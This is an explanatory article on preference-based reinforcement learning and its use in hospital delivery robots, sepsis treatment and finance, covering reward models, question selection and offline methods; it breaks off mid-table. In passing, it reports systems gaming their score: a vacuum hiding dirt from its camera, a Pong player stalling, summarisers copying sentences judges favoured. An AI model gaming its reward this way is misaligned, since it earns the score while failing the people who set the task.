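# Learning from human preferences in healthcare, finance and robotics, and the limits of teaching by preference alone

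## Teaching a machine by comparing its behaviour

Learning from human preferences teaches a machine what to do by showing a person two examples of its behaviour and asking which is better. A program collects many such answers, fits a scoring function to them, and then trains the machine to behave in ways that score highly. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Programmers ordinarily write the scoring function by hand, but in this method the program learns it from people's choices. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, though most people who have heard of it know it from chatbots. It is also an obvious candidate for hospitals, finance and physical robotics, where people can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot specify it.

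A robot that carries medicines and laboratory samples around a hospital can complete its trips and still leave the hospital worse off, so the obvious score, the number of deliveries that arrive on time, leaves out some of its effects. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a fleet of such robots using 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. In their model, staff had to load and unload the robots, help clean them and rescue them when they failed, and the robots queued for a limited number of lifts. With two robots in service, supporting them took 56.4 minutes of staff time per 100 beds per day, while the porters' longer idle periods shrank by 11.5 minutes on the same scale and the share of late or incomplete requests rose slightly. The staffing levels and deadlines were assumptions, so these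 figures are not measurements of the Freiburg hospital.

So a formula for "better" would need weights for lateness, blocked lifts, interrupting a nurse, and presumably startling a patient on crutches. Nobody on the ward could write those weights down, but a porter who watched the robot take two routes could probably say which went better.

Some evidence suggests that hospital staff can judge a robot by watching it. In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), physicians at Sant'Andrea Hospital watched ten videos of an assistive robot and rated its behaviour about 82% acceptable on average. The ratings hardly varied between scenarios, even when the robot blocked someone's way or stopped in the middle of a crowd. The physicians may not have minded, but with a rating scale people can also give every clip a similar score, which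 is harder to do when they are asked which of two clips is better.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes four well-known problems with hand-written scores. A system may earn the score without doing the job, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects any. The score often has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these two purposes conflict. Some events, such as a patient's death, seem to call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. When several aims compete, someone has to set the trade-off between them, often without knowing the right one.

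### The basic terms

At any moment the delivery robot is in a *state* $s$ (its position, the people nearby, the time left) and takes an *action* $a$. Its *policy* $\pi$ is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, usually expressed as probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. Running the policy produces a *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, the sequence of states and actions. A *segment* $\sigma$ is a short piece of a trajectory. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number attached to a single step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over a whole trajectory. A *reward model* is a learned substitute for that reward, a function fitted to people's answers that scores behaviour.

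People can teach a machine in several ways. A *demonstration* is an example of a person carrying out the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system can copy the demonstrated actions directly or infer a reward that would explain them. A *comparison* is a single question to a person about which of two behaviours is better. In *preference-only teaching*, comparisons are the only information a person gives about what is wanted.

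*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) distinguishes comparisons between single actions, between states and between trajectories. A nurse asked whether the robot should turn left or right at a junction has to foresee where each turn leads to answer well. If she watches two whole journeys instead, she can see the consequences that occur within them. For that reason, people are now usually asked to compare trajectories or segments of them.

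### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of the procedure that much later work follows. This version uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and repeats the following steps.

1. The system acts. The policy runs in its environment and generates trajectories. At the start the network's settings are random, so the behaviour is mostly flailing.
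2. A program cuts pairs of segments out of those trajectories and shows them to a person as short film clips, one to two seconds long in these experiments.
3. The person chooses the better clip, or answers that the two are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The program stores the answer with its pair of segments and throws away the pairs she could not compare.
4. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
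5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
6. The improved policy reaches situations that the old one never reached, which supplies new segments to compare, and the loop starts again.

In practice these steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps practising while the person watches clips. This causes some trouble in step 5 because the reward changes while the policy is training on it, so Christiano and colleagues picked algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. They also asked most of their questions early, and asked about half as often once training had run twice as long.

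The reward model saves human time. A deep reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. Once fitted, the reward model scores every step automatically, so people had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour. One simulated robot, a single hopping leg, learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers made those comparisons themselves and knew of no obvious way to write a reward for backflips by hand.

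Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, and it went badly. In the video game Pong, a reward model fitted only to early comparisons sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. The early clips contained nothing like that rally, so no one had had a chance to mark it down. Training pushes the policy towards any behaviour with high predicted reward, including behaviour unlike anything people have compared. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps reveal where those predictions are wrong.

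### From answers to numbers

Step 4 has to turn a pile of choices into a numerical reward. The usual bridge is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the total that the reward model $\hat r$ gives to a segment. The assumption is that a person prefers segment $A$ to segment $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

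Equal totals give a probability of one half, and the probability rises smoothly towards 1 as $A$'s lead grows. The probability depends only on this lead, so totals of 103 and 101 give the same probability as 3 and 1. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these probabilities match what people chose. The measure of mismatch is the *cross-entropy loss*,

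$$L = -\sum \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big],$$

where the sum runs over all stored comparisons and the logarithm is the natural one. If the person chose $A$, then $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$; if she called the clips equally good, both are one half. The loss is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the answer that the person actually gave. Minimising it is the same as choosing the reward model under which the recorded answers are most likely, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out.

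Suppose clip $A$ shows the delivery robot waiting while a patient's bed clears the corridor, clip $B$ shows it squeezing past, and the current reward model gives them total rewards of 3 and 1. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the predicted chance that a nurse prefers $A$ is $20.1 / 22.8 \approx 0.88$. The comparison adds $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$ to the loss if she chooses $A$, but about 2.13 if she chooses $B$, because the model gave that choice a probability of only about 0.12.

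Training also adjusts the reward model about seven times as strongly when she disagrees with it as when she agrees, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals has a size of 0.88 rather than 0.12. If she answers "equally good", the loss is 1.13 here but would be 0.69 if the totals were equal, so training on that answer moves the totals closer together.

The nurse judged a whole clip without saying which moment decided her verdict, but the reward model scores single steps. The model therefore has to infer which moments mattered from many overlapping comparisons. If clips with a near miss keep losing, whatever else they contain, a low reward for the near miss fits the answers best. Abdelkareem and colleagues list tracing a verdict back to the states and actions responsible for it as a general difficulty with comparing trajectories. The plain sum in the formula also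 assumes that the viewer does not care when in the clip something happens.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because it implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better. With a lead of 10, the predicted chance of choosing the worse clip is about 1 in 22,000, and a single mistaken choice would add 10 to the loss. In practice, people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, however easy the comparison is. The researchers therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. No single answer can then add more than about 3 to the loss. In the corridor example, the prediction drops from 0.88 to 0.84. The formula has other limits that are harder to fix, because they concern what a choice between two clips can reveal.

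### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to two groups that developed it independently in 2011 under the name *preference-based reinforcement learning*. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) used preferences between the actions available in a given state. Akrour and colleagues had an expert compare the behaviour of entire policies, then followed this work with *APRIL* (active preference-learning based reinforcement learning) in 2012.

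Christiano and colleagues say they took the same basic approach as Akrour's group. Their 2017 system differed mostly in scale. The earlier systems handled small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and their reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The 2017 system used neural networks on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games. It also compared short clips instead of whole trajectories, so the researchers could gather roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. They ran the experiments with both human contractors and a simulated teacher, a program that answers by looking up the true score, and the two did not always give the same results.

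Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They got good results from 5,000 comparisons when the task was to continue a text in a certain style. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models largely copied whole sentences from the source. The human judges liked these summaries, possibly because they used simple rules of thumb that copying satisfies.

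Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the loop to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. They had first written demonstrations of good answers, which the model learned to imitate before the comparisons started, so the success often credited to preferences is only partly due to them. The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" dates from this period. Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as a broader term than preference learning, covering corrections, advice and ratings as well as comparisons.

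### What makes a sector high-stakes

Almost none of the conditions that made the 2017 experiments low-risk exist in a hospital ward. A simulated robot can fall over without hurting anyone, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a wrong reward in a physical setting may lead to a care robot that injures someone or a self-driving car that endangers other road users. In finance, a wrong reward could cost a person some of their savings.

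The loop also relies on trial and error, and its first attempts are poor. Doctors can't let a program experiment with drug doses on patients. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) study sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They note that treatment policies of this kind have to learn from the records of past patients, with no safe way to try new actions.

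Some outcomes also take too long to appear in a short clip. A second or two is enough to show whether a robot is upright, but it may take days to learn whether a dose of fluid was right, and it can take decades to learn whether a retirement portfolio was a good choice. A rater who compares two short segments may therefore miss the results that matter.

The expertise needed to compare behaviours depends on the task. The 2017 contractors needed only a task description of one or two sentences, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or some $36 at the American minimum wage. Judging a course of sepsis treatment takes a physician. Tan and colleagues call such judgements costly and hard to obtain at scale, so they had a language model grade the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays, and three clinicians reviewed a sample of 150.

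## Why comparing can be easier than demonstrating or steering

The usual argument for comparisons begins with the fact that people can often recognise better behaviour than they can produce. Choosing between two clips takes no skill at operating the machine, and people's choices are supposed to be more reliable than their scores out of ten. If so, someone can guide a system without steering it or showing it a good example of the task. Bıyık draws this conclusion in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* and calls comparisons easy to collect for that reason. The evidence comes mostly from robots and simulated driving, and it supports some steps of the argument better than others.

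### Recognising what one cannot do

Zhang and colleagues liken the human teacher to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but whose feedback still helps. Many robots also have bodies so unlike ours that a person can't use her own movements to show them what to do. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone would have demonstrated a backflip for the one-legged robot that learned to do them from comparisons.

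A learner can even outperform its teacher. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched a program play the video game Bowling and judged its play as good or bad as it went along. The program ended up playing better than they did. This supports the claim that good performance is easier to recognize than to produce, but the experiments didn't test comparisons. Zhang and colleagues add that the outcome may still depend on the trainer's skill at giving feedback. The coach analogy has the same limit, because coaches spend years learning what to look for.

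### What the controls cost

Demonstrating a task on a robot arm usually means *teleoperation*, steering it with a keyboard or another device that often has fewer controls than the arm has joints. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) tested whether comparisons could spare people some of this work. Their method, DemPref, starts with a demonstration, works out which reward functions would make it a sensible thing to do, and then uses a person's comparisons to narrow them down. They tested it against *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward from demonstrations alone.

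Fifteen people taught a real robot arm with seven joints to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. The researchers picked those numbers because the two methods worked about equally well with a simulated user. Participants then watched the arm perform with each learned reward, in a different layout from the one used for training.

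Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would prefer to use DemPref for a similar task in future. Both results had a p-value of 0.0201, meaning that answers at least this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time if people had no real preference. Many participants had struggled with the keyboard, but the group did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so each person waited about eleven minutes in total.

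This study does not show that comparisons are enough, because everyone who used DemPref gave a demonstration first and nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone. Part of the gap may also come from the training layout rather than the keyboard. All the demonstrations used a single layout, and in several cases the demonstration-only robot put so much weight on avoiding the block that it never reached for the goal when the block stood closer. Palan and colleagues expect more varied training layouts would have helped.

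Better controls would probably have helped too. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students taught a robot arm by moving it with their hands, through a virtual-reality interface, or with a spacemouse, a small knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. They needed less practice when they moved the arm by hand (p = 0.038). So comparing probably has a smaller advantage over guiding an arm by hand than over steering it with a keyboard.

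In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) made that comparison using a standard workload questionnaire. Twelve people had answered comparisons, and a separate twelve had guided a robot arm by hand in the same team's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.205), and without the physical item the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparing took less physical effort, but there is no clear sign that it took less mental effort. However, the groups were small and the hand-guiding task was not very taxing, so a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

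### Choices and marks

A numerical score depends on the rater using a consistent scale. Zhang and colleagues describe how this goes wrong when people score a learner's moves as it practises. A trainer may reward an improved move generously, then stop rewarding it once the learner makes it every time, so the same move earns different scores at different stages. Some trainers mostly praise good moves and ignore bad ones, while others mostly punish. Silence can mean approval or disapproval, depending on the instructions the trainer received.

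A comparison avoids some of these problems because the person sees both behaviours at once. If her standards have risen since yesterday, the higher standard applies to both clips. This is a good reason to expect steadier answers, but the problems above come from scoring single moves live, and they may matter less when someone rates whole clips at leisure. A proper test would have the same people both rate and compare the same behaviour.

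A rater can also say that both clips are bad, which a choice between them can't show. Bıyık's group combined ratings with choices when tuning the gait of a powered exoskeleton to its wearer, who has to walk more for every extra question.

### When a demonstration misstates the wish

Most drivers can control a car easily, but their driving may be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the same course in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise their own driving. The students then rated how much they would want each style for everyday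 use and how similar it was to their own.

Overall, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.0121). In each of the four test tasks, between 80% and 93% favoured the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. While watching a replay of their own driving, one student remarked that the car had left more room than they would have. A system that copied these students' driving would often have driven them in a way they liked less than a more defensive style.

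The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. There were only 15 students, but the statistical test has 60 degrees of freedom, so it evidently counted each student's choices in each task as separate evidence. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one task the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The simulator did not move, which may have made speed harder to feel. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who already trusted self-driving cars did want one that matched their own driving.

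Still, even if only some people on some roads want to be driven differently from how they drive, demonstrations don't always show what someone wants. With comparisons, a person at least judges the driving as a passenger, which is the role she will have in the car. However, Basu and colleagues collected ratings rather than comparisons, so their study shows a problem with demonstrations but not that comparisons solve it.

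### How little one answer carries

The main objection to comparisons is that each one conveys so little information. A choice between two clips carries at most one *bit*, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose a program must find which of 1,024 candidate reward functions matches a person's wishes. With ideal questions and error-free answers, each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, so the program needs at least 10 answers, since $2^{10} = 1024$.

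People make mistakes, which lowers the value of every answer. If each answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, it carries at most

$$1 - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits. When one answer in ten is wrong, $H(0.1) \approx 0.47$, so each answer is worth about 0.53 bits and the program needs roughly $10 / 0.53 \approx 19$ of them. When one in four is wrong, an answer is worth only 0.19 bits and the number rises to about 53. A real procedure would need somewhat more, because these figures assume ideal questions and leave no margin for an unlucky run of errors.

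The limit of one bit per comparison matters less than errors and badly chosen questions, because the number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ten perfect answers can pick one candidate out of a thousand, and twenty can pick one out of a million. Errors and badly chosen questions presumably help explain why learning a backflip took 900 comparisons.

A demonstration carries more information than a comparison because it records what the person did at every step. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, acknowledges this as an important limitation of comparisons. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, a program was as accurate with one demonstration and 10 comparisons as it was with 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with an arm. One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons.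 Three demonstrations did worse than one in the reaching task, which the researchers attributed to the poor quality of the demonstrations there.

Each question can also be designed to yield more information. Ranking three options allows six possible orders and so gives at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, while picking the best of five gives at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, the two methods worked equally well, which is roughly what these limits would suggest. The person has to watch more clips for each answer, so they save less time than the reduction in questions suggests.

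### Choosing the question

The standard reply to the objection is *active learning*, in which the program chooses the questions that should teach it most. It keeps a set of plausible reward functions, each described by weights $w$, and considers many possible pairs of trajectories. For each pair it calculates the *mutual information* between the person's answer $q$ and those weights:

$$I(q; w) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big].$$

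$H(q)$ measures how uncertain the program is about the answer. The other term measures how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the reward functions she might have. The best question is easy for the person to answer but has an answer the program can't predict.

In the hospital delivery robot example, suppose the program thinks a nurse is equally likely to care mostly about on-time deliveries or mostly about the robot keeping clear of patients. It could ask her to choose between a fast trip that passes close to a patient and a slow trip that gives the patient plenty of room. If each kind of nurse picks her expected favourite 90% of the time, the program's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, and 0.47 bits of that come from the randomness in the nurse's own choice. Her answer would therefore provide, on average, the remaining 0.53 bits as information about which kind of nurse she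 is. Comparing two nearly identical fast trips would provide no information. The program would be just as unsure of the answer, but all of that uncertainty would come from the nurse choosing at random, whichever kind she is.

Bıyık reports that choosing questions this way made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier selection methods. His group was testing its own method against the baselines of the time. Searching for a good pair before every question takes a lot of computing, so his group has also developed ways to choose questions in batches so that people wait less.

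In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the program also redesigns the scene. It draws several plausible reward functions and plans the best route for each. Then it looks for surroundings, such as an arrangement of objects on a table, that make a comparison between two of those routes most informative. Twenty-five people answered six questions per task. The median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one was 0.97 for carrying a cup across a table and 0.78 for navigating streets, compared with 0.51 and 0.38 for a simpler method that planned routes from a single best guess at the reward.

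A question can be informative in theory and still be hard for a person to understand. Tung and colleagues also tested a method that showed random movements in random surroundings. It competed well with CRED at street navigation when a program supplied the answers, partly because the movements were more varied, as they didn't have to reach the goal. With real people, its correlation on that task was 0.57. They rated the ease of choosing at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 6 for CRED. A participant in the DemPref study similarly complained that it was "tricky" to work out what the questions were asking.

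The formula doesn't account for this kind of difficulty. It gives a lower score to questions whose two options are about equally good, but it assumes the person can see what each clip shows. If confusing clips raise her error rate from one in ten to one in four, she needs nearly three times as many questions, which removes much of the benefit of choosing them cleverly.

Merker and colleagues' program discards what it had inferred about features that people handled carelessly in earlier demonstrations, such as how close a mug of coffee passes to a person. It then targets its questions at those features and names the relevant one in a short explanation, so that people know what to look at. In simulation, targeting the questions improved the results by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, targeting the questions and adding explanations each improved the learned reward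 after ten questions, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. The researchers identified the neglected feature themselves in that study, so it did not test whether the program could find it.

Attending to one feature reveals little about how much that feature matters compared with the rest. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" it. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit of the explained questions peaked early and then shrank.

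Both groups also told their participants what the robot should do, so that there was a right answer to check against. Their results therefore show how well people can communicate a goal they have been given. People expressing their own preferences may be slower and less consistent, particularly if they haven't decided what they want.

### When judging is the hard part

In these robot experiments, an untrained person could see most of what mattered, such as whether the cup went over the laptop. Exoskeleton wearers may be even better judges, since they feel each gait directly. But only a clinician can compare two courses of sepsis treatment, which are lists of fluids, drugs and blood pressures.

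Even with simple robots, people can prefer a movement that looks better to one that scores higher. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips, with each clip's total reward printed above it as a tie-breaker. In some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. For a household robot, that may be a fair complaint and a sign that the programmer's reward left something out. In healthcare, the same preference could mean rejecting a clumsy-looking course of treatment that keeps the patient alive.

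Difficult controls are a major reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations in robotics, but this reason mostly disappears in medicine and finance. A doctor can enter a dose and an investor can place an order with a few keystrokes. Hospital records already hold an enormous number of past treatment decisions. Those decisions may be poor, but not because the controls were hard to use.

Judging can be much harder with investment results. Suppose one portfolio earns an average of two percentage points a year more than another, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of ten points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the better portfolio will finish behind in about 42% of years. An investor who judged by a single year's results would choose the worse portfolio that often, and each of her answers would provide about 0.02 bits of information. Picking one of 1,024 candidates would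 then take around 550 comparisons. A financial adviser could do better by looking at costs and risks instead of last year's return, but the reward model would then be learning the adviser's preferences.

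## Producing options to compare without putting anyone at risk

People can only compare two behaviours once something has produced them. In the standard training loop, the learner has to try bad behaviour before anyone can rank it lower, and on a hospital ward that would mean giving a patient the wrong dose.

A program can make many mistakes while it learns. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard reinforcement learning program to collect apples in a virtual arena without walls, where it lost a point each time it fell off the edge. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on.

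To obtain clips without causing new accidents, a program can replay recorded behaviour, or it can fit a simulator to the records and show people new, simulated behaviour.

### Replaying the records

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) call their version of the first approach OPRL. "Offline" means that the learner uses stored data and never acts in the world while learning. OPRL takes short segments from the stored trajectories and pairs them at random. It also trains several reward models, each from a different random starting point. If a fraction $p$ of the models gives the first segment of a pair a higher reward, their disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they are evenly split.

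A person compares the pair on which the reward models' predictions differ most, the program refits the models, and the process repeats. After the last round, the program scores every recorded step with the learned reward and trains a policy on the scored records.

The policy can do things that nobody in the records did. One of the researchers compared short movements through an open maze and favoured those that fitted a counter-clockwise circuit. No recording contained a complete circuit, but the policy learned to circle repeatedly by joining pieces of different journeys. In medicine, such a policy might recommend a course of treatment that no single patient ever received, as long as the individual steps appear in the records.

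In most of these experiments, a program that looked up the true reward answered the questions. In a small pilot, six people taught the system to reach a goal in a maze, and the best version scored 122.6, against 134.6 for a policy trained on the true reward. All six also taught it the circuit.

Shin and colleagues also took standard test datasets and replaced every reward with zero or with the average reward. On many of them, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained with the true rewards. One simulated hopping robot scored 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 with a constant one. When the records come from experts, many offline algorithms more or less copy the experts, whatever the reward. So a treatment policy trained on hospital records may match good doctors without having learned anything from the comparisons.

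OPRL also limits the questions to things that have already happened, and it can waste them on comparisons that don't help find the best treatment. For example, two reward models may disagree strongly about which of two terrible treatments is worse. *OPRIDE* (2026) similarly argues that choosing questions by disagreement is an inefficient way to find the best policy, and instead looks for differences in value within the recorded data.

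### Imagining the behaviour instead

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had the program invent its own clips. Their method, ReQueST, first fits a *learned simulator*, a model that predicts what will happen after each action. The program then searches for sequences of actions that would make useful clips in that simulator. It looks for four kinds:

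- behaviour that the reward models disagree about
- behaviour with very high predicted reward, some of which may be bad behaviour that the model has wrongly scored as good
- behaviour with very low predicted reward, so that a person can confirm what is dangerous
- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged so far.

A clip can be informative and still make no sense, so the search also favours realistic clips. If it favours realism too little, people can't understand the clips, and if it favours realism too much, the program shows only ordinary behaviour and people never judge the strange cases.

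The users in these experiments were simulated, and they labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing clips. In a navigation task, the finished system never entered an unsafe state, while systems trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But the simulator had learned from random movements, so in a real setting the dangerous exploration would still have happened at an earlier stage.

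Rahtz and colleagues removed that step and used real people throughout. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering around the arena, with instructions to explore it thoroughly without doing anything unsafe. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve with the mouse to show how well things were going at each moment. These curves carry more information than comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons would have been enough. The researchers also programmed in a bonus for eating an apple, because the curves alone would have taught the agent to stand next to one.

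The system collected two of the three apples on average. Random movement collected one, and the standard program from the start of this section collected all three. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard training, and all of those falls were contractors' mistakes. When the researchers removed every recording that contained such a mistake and repeated the process, the finished system was about as safe as before.

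The system could learn to avoid falls without any recorded falls because people could see when a clip approached the edge and rated it lower. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers give no such warning. For example, a porcelain cup held by a robot above a stone floor is safe until the robot lets go.

People also spent sixteen times as long showing how the arena worked as explaining what they wanted. A hospital already has records of how patients respond to treatment, which should save most of that effort, but those records come from doctors who were treating patients rather than exploring.

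### How Sim-OPRL chooses a question

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sim-OPRL, a method that collects comparisons between imagined behaviours.

1. The program fits five *transition models* to the records. Each one predicts the next state from the current state and action, and each learns from a different random sample of the data. They tend to agree where the records are plentiful and to diverge where they are thin.
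2. It fits five reward models to the answers collected so far, again on different samples. These stand for the set of rewards that are still plausible.
3. For each reward model, it finds the policy that would be best if that model were right. It does this inside the learned simulator and subtracts a penalty wherever the transition models disagree.
4. It runs each of these policies ten times in the simulator and picks the two trajectories whose ranking the reward models disagree about most.
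5. Someone compares the two, and the program returns to step 2.
6. When the questions run out, it trains a final policy to earn as much as it can, on average, when each step is worth

$$\hat R - (\lambda_T u_T + \lambda_R u_R).$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average of the reward models, $u_R$ measures how much they disagree, $u_T$ does the same for the transition models, and the two $\lambda$s set how cautious the policy is.

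Suppose some reward models give the highest score to taking patients off a ventilator early, and others to keeping their oxygen steady for longer. Sim-OPRL would show one imagined patient treated in each way. It would need fewer questions than OPRL because it would leave out treatments that none of the reward models scores highest.

The method is optimistic about rewards while it collects preferences. A policy remains a candidate if any plausible reward model ranks it best, until someone's answers rule it out. The method is pessimistic about dynamics, meaning how patients respond to treatment, because the answers can't resolve that uncertainty. A doctor can say which imagined patient did better, but her choice doesn't reveal whether a real patient would have responded the same way. When choosing the final policy, the method is pessimistic about rewards too, because there will be no more answers.

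Suppose the transition models estimate the chance that a drug will bring a patient's blood pressure back to normal. Their estimates range from 0.68 to 0.72 for a common kind of patient, and from 0.2 to 0.8 for a rare kind. Sim-OPRL adds up the gap between the highest and lowest estimates for both outcomes, success and failure, which gives 0.08 for the common patient and 1.2 for the rare one. If the largest possible total reward is 1 and $\lambda_T = 1$, the penalty for giving the drug to the rare patient is larger than any reward it could bring. The policy will avoid the drug for that patient, even if it works.

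### What the error bound means

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. With the logarithmic factors shortened to $L_T$ and $L_R$, it is

$$V^{*} - \hat V \;\le\; H R_{\max} C_T \sqrt{\frac{c_T L_T}{N_o}} \;+\; 2\kappa \sqrt{\frac{c_R L_R}{N_p}}.$$

$V^{*}$ and $\hat V$ are the average total rewards of the best policy and the learned one. The first term comes from imperfect knowledge of how the world works. It grows with the episode length $H$ and the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$, and shrinks as the number of recorded steps $N_o$ rises. The second comes from imperfect knowledge of what people want, and shrinks as the number of comparisons $N_p$ rises. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some comparisons can be so one-sided that the answer reveals little about how much better the preferred option is. $L_T$ and $L_R$ grow with the variety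 of models under consideration, and $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants.

$C_T$ measures *coverage*, meaning how well the records include the situations and actions that the best policy would lead to. It is at most the largest ratio of how often the best policy would reach a state and take some action there to how often the people in the records did. If the best policy would reach some state and give a drug there 30 times as often as the doctors did, the ratio for that state and action is 30. If the doctors never gave the drug in that state, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee may be useless.

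Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the second term but doesn't change the first, so a hospital can't reduce the shortfall caused by poor records by hiring more doctors to answer questions. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon_T$ is the first term. Suppose the target is to come within 20 points of the best policy. If gaps in the records account for 5 points, the answers can account for another 15. If the gaps account for 15, only 5 points are left, and the program needs nine times as many comparisons.

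When applied to OPRL, the same analysis multiplies the second term by another coverage factor, because recorded trajectories may not resemble the ones that need ranking. Sim-OPRL avoids this factor by generating trajectories from the policies still under consideration.

The proof assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true dynamics are among the models under consideration. It also uses exact sets of plausible models, which the working program replaces with five networks and hand-picked values of $\lambda$. The proof is therefore a better guide to what affects the error than to how large the error will be in a hospital.

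### The sepsis experiment

Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over six runs with 95% confidence intervals. The method in the last column is allowed to try its policies in the true environment.

| Task | Recorded pairs, chosen by uncertainty (OPRL) | Imagined pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Pairs from the true environment |
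|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state toy problem | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| Small grid | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
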